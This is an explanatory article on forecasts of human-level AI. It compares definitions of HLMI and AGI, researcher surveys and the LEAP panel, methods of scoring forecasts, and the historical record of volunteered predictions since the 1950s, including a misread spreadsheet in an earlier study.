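# Forecasts of human-level AI by small groups and large laboratories, and their track records

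## What is being forecast, by whom, and how a forecast is scored

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Most of the companies trying to build it call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People have been forecasting its arrival since the 1950s, and current forecasts differ by decades. For example, a ten-person company might predict human-level AI in two years, a large laboratory with billions of dollars and its own data centres in three, and a panel of academics in twenty-five, leaving readers to decide which forecast to believe.

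The three may disagree partly because they mean different things by the term. They may also disagree because a founder raising money and a professor filling in a questionnaire see different evidence and have different reasons to name a date. Their past forecasts can help in judging their current ones, up to a point. But who forecasts accurately and who is likely to build human-level AI are separate questions, and evidence on one is weak evidence on the other. The ten-person company, for example, could miss the year by a decade and still invent something essential to it.

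### Three definitions

Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. A machine that existed only in a laboratory would therefore count. "Every task" includes physical ones, such as wiring a house.

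The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is a series of monthly surveys that began in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's purpose as tracking what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public believe about AI. In spring 2026 its organisers asked about AGI, using a definition given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The system must be on the market. In every primarily non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (better than nine in ten colleagues) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The human standard is fixed at 2025 performance, so it does not rise if workers improve with AI's help. The forecast comes true when more than half of the panelists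 agree that such a system exists, so it is partly a forecast of the panel's own opinion.

Companies use the term AGI more loosely. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* says only "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, a researcher in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to both definitions in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. She argued that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that "smarter" doesn't specify which humans or at what tasks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI "this blurry thing" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, and said in the same interview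 that "we're into the AGI era now".

| Definition | Work covered | Whom the machine must beat | Cost limit | Must be on sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, physical ones included | Human workers | Cheaper than people | No |
| AGI (LEAP, 2026) | 90% of non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation | A 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Five times human cost | Yes |
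| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | "Most" economically valuable work | "Humans", unspecified | None | No |

A system on sale that outperforms nearly all desk workers, but costs three times as much and cannot do manual work, would meet LEAP's definition of AGI. It would fail the HLMI definition on both physical tasks and price. If a laboratory had machines, including robots, that could do everything more cheaply than people but kept them off the market, that would be HLMI but not LEAP's AGI. Neither definition is simply a harder version of the other, so adding a few years to a date for one does not give a date for the other. The charter's definition is easier to meet than either, at least on a natural reading of "most". A laboratory head who expects AGI in three years therefore may not disagree with an academic who expects HLMI in twenty-five.

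Real systems raise the same difficulty because their abilities are uneven. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks carried out through a computer's command line. The society found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* tries to supply one. It takes the versatility of a well-educated adult as the standard, divides it into ten cognitive domains, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI had already arrived with the first large language models, which were general even though they were barely articulate.

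Even small changes in wording can affect a forecast. Grace and colleagues asked one group of respondents the HLMI question, about when machines could do all tasks, and asked a separate group when machines could take over all occupations. The second group's forecast was about seventy years later. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the dates differ so much.

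### The people who forecast

The recorded forecasts come from four kinds of forecaster. Small groups are start-ups, non-profits and independent teams trying to build human-level AI without the money and computing power to train frontier models. Large laboratories have both. Academics study AI and publish on it. Independent forecasters make predictions for a living or as a pastime, but don't build AI.

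These categories of forecaster overlap. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading conferences and in a leading journal. Company scientists publish there too, so "academics" is shorthand. LEAP's experts also include industry leaders. Independent forecasters range from superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts mostly on politics and economics, to small specialist teams such as the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that group's own milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", which is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without the AI ones.

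80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes the characteristic weaknesses of each kind of forecaster. Company leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but they gain from excitement about AI, and only people who believe in the technology come to lead such companies. This creates a selection effect, in which the people whose forecasts reach the public differ systematically from those whose forecasts do not. A broad sample of researchers suffers less from this effect, but publishing papers on one kind of algorithm is poor training for judging trends across a whole field, as Grace and colleagues concede about their own respondents. Superforecasters have that training, but they earned their reputations on questions that settle within months or a few years, and their skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away. The superforecasters who know AI well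 also tend to be people who already found it important, so their forecasts are subject to a selection effect too.

Organisations also change category as they grow. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all began small. Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, described OpenAI to a committee of the US House of Representatives as a non-profit research company. By 2026 it was training a model on more than 100,000 specialised chips, and OpenAI's *Our principles* acknowledges that it is "a much larger force in the world" than a few years earlier. A speaker is therefore best classed by the size of the organisation when the statement was made. A prediction that DeepMind's founders made in their first year still counts as a small group's prediction, even though the company later grew with Google's money.

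If groups were classed by their present size, every small group that succeeded would be counted as a large laboratory, along with its early forecasts, and only those that stayed small or shut down would be counted as small groups. Small groups would then look like worse builders than they were, and perhaps like worse forecasters too. Classing groups by their size at the time of the forecast avoids this but leaves some hard cases. OpenAI in 2018 was small by today's standards, yet Clark could already describe much of its work as pushing the frontier of AI capabilities.

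### Scoring a forecast

Most published dates are medians, which can mean two things. The median of a group's forecasts is the middle answer. If five people say 2028, 2031, 2040, 2050 and 2090, the median is 2040, and it would still be 2040 if the last person had said 2300. A single forecaster's median is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Grace and colleagues used a mixture of the two. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. They fitted a smooth curve through each respondent's three points, averaged the curves and took the year at which the average reached 50%.

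If a forecaster's median dates are well calibrated, about half of the events will still happen after those dates. One late event is therefore little evidence of bias, but ten late events in ten unrelated forecasts show a bias toward early dates.

If a forecaster states probabilities, we can check their calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match actual frequencies. About 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. But a forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. If fifty out of a hundred events occur, someone who gave each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, even though their forecasts don't distinguish the events that happened from those that didn't.

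The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, reflects this difference. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If an event fails to happen, a forecast of 80% scores 0.8² = 0.64 and a forecast of 10% scores 0.1² = 0.01. Lower is better, and the scores are averaged over many forecasts. The forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. A second forecaster sorts the same hundred events into fifty likely ones, at 90%, and fifty unlikely ones, at 10%. If 45 of the likely events and 5 of the unlikely ones happen, this forecaster is just as well calibrated but averages 0.09.

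The score also rewards candour. If an event truly has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q. A founder who privately believes 60% and publicly says 90% should expect 0.33 instead of 0.24. Exaggeration costs something, provided that somebody keeps score.

Founders and executives, however, seldom state probabilities and instead say something like "two years". Such forecasts can be scored with a cruder measure, the delay ratio, which is the time the event actually took divided by the time predicted for it. A company that promises a product in six months and ships it after fifteen has a delay ratio of 2.5. The ratio is below 1 when the event comes early. In 2022, AI researchers expected that AI would not write simple Python programs until about 2027, and 80,000 Hours judges that it could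 do so perhaps in 2023 and certainly by 2024. The predicted five years took one or two, a delay ratio of 0.2 to 0.4. Unlike a count of years, the ratio makes short and long forecasts comparable, since being four years late gives a ratio of 3 on a two-year forecast but only 1.2 on a twenty-year one.

### Forecasts whose date has not come

Until an event happens, we can calculate only a minimum for a forecast's delay ratio. If someone said "two years" in 2020 and the event still hasn't happened in 2026, the ratio is at least 3. Human-level AI under the stricter definitions hasn't happened, so we can't yet fully score long-range forecasts of it. We have to choose among partial records, and the one that is most tempting to use is misleading.

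That record is the list of expired dates. Until human-level AI arrives, every expired date for it is a miss, however skilled the forecaster. Suppose that in 2020 ten people name ten evenly spaced dates, 2022, 2024 and so on up to 2040, and that the event comes in 2031. At the end of 2026 three dates have expired, all of them wrong, so a critic could fairly report that every forecast tested so far has failed. Yet the group as a whole did well. Its median was 2031, and the people who said 2030 and 2032, whose dates had not expired by the end of 2026, missed by a year.

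The distortion matters most when comparing groups. A start-up that forecasts human-level AI in two years can be proved wrong in two years, while a professor who says twenty-five years will not see that date pass until mid-century. The professor looks careful in the meantime, even if the true answer is seven years. Expired forecasts do count against the people who made them, especially someone who has predicted "two years" three times in a row, but they don't show that the professor was right.

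Forecasts that are still open can greatly change a success rate. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists eleven prominent predictions about AI. By early September five had been settled, and one of those had come true, a success rate of 20%. If all six open predictions come true, the rate will be 64%, and if none does, it will be 9%. The site also selects the most prominent predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful.

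Forecasters who give probabilities for a range of years, rather than naming a single year, can be tested sooner. The combined forecast published by Grace and colleagues gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. This part of the forecast will score 0.01 if HLMI has not arrived by the end of that year, and 0.81 if it has. Even this test provides little evidence of accuracy, because the thousands of answers all concern one question with a single outcome.

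Intermediate milestones provide more outcomes for scoring forecasts, and provide them sooner. The research organisation METR measures the length of the software tasks an AI model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists what the best result would be at 80% success by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

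Milestones have their own weakness, because their link to human-level AI is itself a guess. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out the goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 99.9% on it in one configuration, and that the foundation warns against reading a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. A forecaster could have correctly predicted the month of that score and still be wrong by decades about when a machine will do a lawyer's whole job.

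## When researchers expect human-level AI, from surveys and panels

Most public predictions about AI come from people who volunteered them. In a survey, the organiser chooses whom to ask and gives them set questions. This reduces the selection effect but doesn't remove it, because many people ignore the invitation. Surveys have placed a 50% chance of human-level AI at dates ranging from the 2020s to the 2160s. Question wording explains more of that spread than respondents' professions do.

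### Surveys from 1973 to 2013

The British AI researcher Donald Michie published an early poll in 1973. He had asked 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or near the field, how long it would take computers to reach adult human intelligence. The median answer was fifty years or more, or the early 2020s at the earliest. In 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence. The median estimate gave a machine an even chance of passing the Turing test, in which it must be mistaken for a human in conversation, by about 2040. Most people who attend such a conference already think human-level AI is within reach, so these 21 can't be treated as representative of the field.

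Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported a larger survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013. It defined HLMI as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is easier than beating human workers at every task. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 (31%) responded. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

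Those 170 people came from four groups with very different response rates. Of 111 people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 72 replied, compared with only 29 of the hundred most-cited authors in AI. The conference-goers made up 42% of the sample and the most-cited authors 17%. The median date was 2040 for the conference-goers and 2050 for the most-cited authors, so the combined median would probably have been somewhat later if everyone had replied at the same rate.

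### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asked AI researchers almost identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the first two surveys, it wrote to researchers who had published at two leading conferences. In 2023 it expanded to five conferences and a journal, and wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people. The table shows the year by which respondents thought each event had a 50% chance of happening. "Full automation of labour" means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

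| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040–2050 | Not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date barely moved in six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than one year. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the survey closed on 3 August 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and the next survey went out that October. The obvious explanation is that researchers revised their forecasts after seeing what the new systems could do, but the pool of respondents also changed between the two surveys, which may account for some of the shift.

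Following the same individuals avoids that problem. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019 that included some people who had also answered in 2016. Its definition was a little looser, covering "every or almost every task" that humans can do. The full sample gave an even chance by 2060, close to the AI Impacts dates of the time. Among the people who answered in both years, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, but there were too few of them for the change to be statistically significant. If the change was real, researchers were moving their forecasts later a few years before the field as a whole moved its forecasts earlier.

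AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the researchers' 2024 answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2047 forecast is now three years old and probably overstates how far off researchers think HLMI is.

A response rate of 15% leaves plenty of room for bias, since the 85% who didn't respond might think differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by paying respondents, sending reminders and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's opinions would have less influence on whether they took part. Grace notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was 53%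 larger, had a response rate of 4%.

For 2023, AI Impacts also looked up details of people who had not replied. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. People who had taken their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, and those who responded expected HLMI earlier than others did. Correcting for that would make the forecast date slightly earlier, whereas critics of the survey usually suspect that a correction would make it later. These checks cannot detect differences of opinion between respondents and non-respondents with the same background.

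Grace calls the dates rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable. But she argues that policymakers have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are better than an unstated one.

### How wording changes the date

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to the HLMI question or the full-automation question, so the two groups should have held similar views. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the 69-year gap between their answers. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found large gaps, of 77 and 104 years.

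The order of the questions may partly explain the gap. Before estimating a date for all occupations, respondents considered several specific ones, including their own, AI researcher, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone who has been thinking about machines in general.

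Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts gave some respondents a probability, such as 50%, and asked in which year the event would become that likely. It gave others a year and asked how likely the event was by then. If researchers had settled opinions, the two questions would get matching answers, but those asked to name a year have tended to give earlier dates. This suggests that many of them produce an estimate on the spot.

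In the 2023 survey, AI researchers expected machines to match human workers by 2047 or by 2116, depending on the question, so anyone quoting either date should at least include the question. Comparisons over time are safer because AI Impacts kept the wording almost constant and both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts, recommended combining the answers to both questions into one forecast. Adamczewski was only moderately confident that this was an improvement. One objection is that it averages two contradictory answers, and there may be nobody whose opinion lies between them. He was much more confident in his second recommendation, to show the range of individual answers alongside the average. The same median year can come from a group that mostly agrees or from one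 in which half expect HLMI within fifteen years and half expect it next century.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The AI Impacts surveys draw a new sample each time and include only published AI researchers. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, surveys the same people each time and includes several professions. At its launch in 2025 it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. More than half the computer scientists were professors, and 20 of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

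Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel two questions about when AGI would arrive. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, if it happened. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

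The 2050 date is easy to misquote, because it leaves out the one chance in five that AGI doesn't arrive this century. To include it, we can multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

A 50% chance lies halfway between the last two figures, so if the probability rises steadily over those fifteen years, it reaches 50% in about 2057. This date is approximate because it assumes a straight line between two points and multiplies the median answers to two different questions, though no single panelist may have given both answers. Panelists who doubt that AGI will come this century probably also give later dates for it if it does, and multiplying medians ignores that link.

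Even 2057 is hard to compare with the 2047 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. LEAP's panelists gave the later date although their definition of AGI is less demanding on physical work and cost, and although they had seen two and a half more years of rapid progress. One possible reason is that LEAP requires a system on sale and a majority vote, either of which could come years after the technology. The economists and policy specialists on the panel might also be more cautious than AI researchers, but the comparison of professions below gives little support to that explanation.

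The panel's answers about AI's effects seem slightly inconsistent with its dates for AGI. LEAP uses a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave an average 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, but the calculation above puts the chance of AGI by 2039 at only about 20%. Averages are higher than medians when a few people give very high answers, which could explain some of the difference. The rest would mean either that some experts expect AI to matter as much as agriculture before it can do a professional's job, or that their answers contradict each other.

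Superforecasters used to be more conservative than the experts. In the first three surveys, in 2025, they predicted less progress than the experts on 26% of the questions about AI's advance, and more on only 4%. By spring 2026 they expected AGI sooner than the experts did. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years before the experts did. Among panelists who rated AI's effect by 2040 in both years, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points on Silver's scale and the experts' by 0.20. Progress over the previous year had evidently surprised the superforecasters more, but it surprised many experts too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had generally expected too little progress over eighteen months. This is a weak reason to suspect that their long-range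 dates are too late.

### A question about votes, reported as a question about chances

A question in one of LEAP's first surveys described three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer. The institute initially misreported this question, saying that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

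As *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out, the institute asked panelists to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as best matching the progress made. That is a forecast of a vote share, which can't be converted into a probability without further information. For example, one panelist might feel certain that progress will be moderate, but expect about a quarter of the panel to be easily impressed and vote for "rapid". Another might think there is a one-in-four chance of progress so rapid that everyone votes for it, and otherwise expect no such votes. Both panelists' best estimate of the vote share for "rapid" is 25%, although only the second thinks rapid progress could happen.

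The critic also complained that the report had left out the words "best matching", which matter because a panelist could choose the rapid scenario as the closest of the three without thinking it had come true. The critic added that even the slow scenario described a very capable AI, so someone who expected AI to stall had no suitable option.

The institute accepted the first two criticisms and changed its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Before the correction, the 23% had looked like an expert probability of near-human AI by 2030. The institute kept the wording of the options, arguing that the panelists understood "best matching" to also cover progress slower than the slow scenario. The AGI question of spring 2026 doesn't present a share of panelists as a probability. It asks for the probability that more than half the panel will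 agree, so its 80% is a probability, though of a vote's outcome.

### Is industry bolder than academia?

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) compares the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, who all answer the same questions. The groups were compared in pairs on each question, and 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. With a threshold of 5%, chance alone would produce about 20. The institute concluded that the professions largely expect the same future, although people often assume that those who work in the AI industry expect faster progress than academics do.

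The experts disagree a good deal. When asked what share of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040 would come from AI-discovered drugs, the quarter of experts with the highest forecasts said 50% or more, and the quarter with the lowest said 10% or less. Knowing whether someone is a professor or an engineer does little to predict whether their forecast is high or low.

The clear gap in LEAP is between its experts and the heads of the leading companies, whose predictions of human-level or superhuman AI the institute summarised as falling between 2026 and 2029. LEAP can't establish that these companies' employees are less bold than their leaders, because only 20 of its 76 industry members worked for the five leading companies. If all 20 were bolder than everyone else in the group, and the other 56 thought exactly as academics do, the median of the whole industry group would move from the middle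 of those 56 to about two-thirds of the way up. Individuals disagree so widely on some questions that a comparison of groups this small could easily miss that shift.

A survey suggests that staff at one large laboratory expect more from AI by 2030 than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 US adults largely the same questions in August 2026. Among the employees, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs.

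This comparison is with the general public, not with academics, and any group of specialists would show some of the gap. LEAP's experts, for example, predicted more progress than the public in most of its forecasts. Anthropic's staff also do unusual work, much of it programming, which AI already does well, so their answers about their own jobs don't apply to nursing or law. Sacher and colleagues found that, among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of US adults said it had cut a task to a quarter of the usual time or less. The staff may therefore expect more of AI partly because of their experience with it, and partly because people who expect little of it have less reason to join a company that builds it. A survey at one point in time can't separate the two explanations.

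On present evidence, the AI industry as a whole is not noticeably bolder in its forecasts than academia, but the forecasts of staff at at least one large laboratory may be closer to their leaders' than to those of LEAP's experts. Neither source shows whether start-up staff differ from the staff of large laboratories, because LEAP combines both into one industry group and Sacher and colleagues surveyed the employees of one company. The closest comparison comes from Müller and Bostrom, who found a ten-year difference between the most-cited authors in AI and people who attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, where small groups presented much of their work. Many of those attendees were academics, so even that difference may reflect an interest in general intelligence more than employment in a small group.

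## Predictions volunteered in public since the 1950s

Hardly anyone surveyed experts about human-level AI between the early 1970s and 2005, so for most of the field's history the record consists of dates that people chose to announce in books, talks and interviews. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Grace (2015) wrote in *Update on all the AI predictions* that this collection and the surveys together contained every public prediction that AI Impacts knew of.

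The collection weakly supports the common conclusion that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. A misread spreadsheet led to the other common conclusion, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's.

### Cleaning the collection

AI Impacts later cut the 95 predictions to 65. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, it removed duplicates, summaries of surveys, statements about something other than general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It also tried to correct for biased collection. For example, one group had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later, or never, but the original collection recorded only the "within 70 years" answers as predictions.

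Muehlhauser (2016), who had helped commission the original search, traced 46 of the 65 predictions in even the cleaned collection to three social circles. Five came from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Most of those interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created. Muehlhauser suspected that searchers with different acquaintances would have found a rather different set of predictions.

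Turning each statement into a year also takes judgement. A prediction that AI will come "within about 100 years" could be dated to the end of that period or to its midpoint. The original analysis used midpoints. AI Impacts used the first year from which the statement implied that AI was more likely than not. On the cleaned collection, the midpoint method gives a median of 2030 and AI Impacts' method gives 2037.

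### Early dates that have passed

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser found that, in context, Simon was describing what would be technically possible. Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as working in rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that Simon's essay had held up remarkably well as a forecast of how people and machines would divide work. The technical forecast still failed, since no machine in 1980 came close to doing all the work a man can do.

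The most quotable early prediction may not be genuine. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and years later he said that Darrach had made it up. Darrach was careless. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described watching the robot Shakey at work, although Bert Raphael, one of its builders, said that the team never demonstrated anything for him. However, Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, and that date has also passed.

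The mathematician I. J. Good revised his forecast repeatedly. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he predicted 1978, and in 1970 he predicted 1994, plus or minus ten years. He described the machine a little differently each time, but his central date was always between 16 and 24 years away.

### Always twenty years away?

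*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested whether other people's predictions followed the same pattern by measuring the time between each of the 95 statements and the date it gave. The most common range was 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 34 statements (36%). One popular explanation is that a researcher who says "twenty years" can claim to be working on something important without much risk of being proved wrong before retirement.

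They also tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between people's ages and how many years away they predicted AI would be.

The twenty-year pattern is weaker than its reputation suggests. Almost two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the range, and some forecasters, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in the collection more than once. A constant interval is also not necessarily a mistake, because a forecaster who spends ten years learning that a problem is harder than it looked should move the date back.

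If forecasters as a group were learning when AI would arrive, their predictions should put it closer as the years go by. AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 put AI similar distances away. But most of the 65 predictions date from within twenty years of one another, so the distance had little time to shrink. However, the six earliest predictions, from before 1980, all put AI less than thirty years away, and the median for the whole collection was thirty years. If each had been equally likely to fall on either side of the median, the chance of all six falling below it would be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%.

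The 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still reports the pattern, which it calls "moving horizon" bias, but notes that little data supports it. Recent predictions fit it badly. In *2025 in AI predictions*, the blogger jessicata collected dozens of statements made that year and found a large cluster of people who expected very large effects from AI by 2030, whereas the usual interval of 15 to 25 years would give 2040 to 2050. Jessicata preferred to collect near-term predictions, so the list can't show how many people named later dates, but five years or less has clearly become a popular answer.

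### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala also found that experts and non-experts gave almost identical predictions. Of the 62 expert predictions they counted, 34% put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39% of the 33 non-expert predictions. The rest of the two distributions looked much the same. They concluded that nobody seemed to be an expert on when AI would arrive.

However, Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published spreadsheet had no column dividing people into experts and non-experts. It had eight columns recording how each person had arrived at a prediction, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". A mark under "expert authority" seems to have meant that the predictor was either an expert who relied on intuition without giving further reasons or a non-expert who relied on the opinions of experts.

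That mark appeared on 62 predictions and was missing from 33, the same numbers as in the paper. Sotala suggested that he and Armstrong must have read the column as a list of experts, and both accepted that the finding rested on an error.

The misreading classed experts who gave reasons as non-experts, including the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter. It also classed journalists who relied on experts as experts, including Darrach, who wrote about Shakey. Kurzweil, Good and three others appeared in both groups because they had explained their reasoning on some occasions and not on others. So the comparison was mostly between predictions with reasons and predictions without them.

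Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, so the column overlapped a good deal with real expertise. The error therefore removes the evidence that experts and non-experts make similar predictions, but doesn't prove that their predictions differ. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) notes that non-experts may simply repeat what experts tell them, so even a correct finding of similarity would have been hard to interpret.

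### AGI researchers and other AI researchers

AI Impacts made a new comparison of the predictors by field. The table's counts of people and median years cover statements made since 2000, and the medians come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. Armstrong calculated the shares in the last two columns, and AI Impacts published them with the correction.

| Group | People | Median year | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
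|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, but each figure is based on very few people. The shares also seem to include statements from before 2000, since no whole number out of 16 people gives 27%, but 6 out of 22 does. The 54% for AGI researchers matches 7 out of 13. If both groups were equally likely to choose a date 10 to 25 years ahead, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in nine.

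The 18-year gap between the medians of AGI researchers and other AI researchers is somewhat better evidence. Eleven of the 13 AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher, so one or two extreme answers can't have produced the gap. But the statements span at least twelve years, and AI Impacts hadn't checked whether the AGI researchers had simply made their predictions earlier than the others. It had also sorted people into the two groups quickly, relying mainly on one colleague's knowledge of the field.

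"AGI researcher" is only a proxy for "member of a small group". In the 2000s, many of the people who said they were working on general intelligence belonged to small teams, but AI Impacts sorted people by research interest, not employer. A university professor who studied general intelligence would count as an AGI researcher, while the founder of a speech-recognition start-up would count as an ordinary AI researcher. The collection also largely predates large laboratories that were openly trying to build human-level AI, so we can't use it to judge whether small groups make bolder predictions than those laboratories.

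### Selection or knowledge?

*Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) offers several explanations for the gap. AGI researchers may know something the rest of the field doesn't yet know. They may underestimate how long their own projects will take, as people commonly do. Or there may be a selection effect, in which people who already expected human-level AI soon were more likely to take up the subject.

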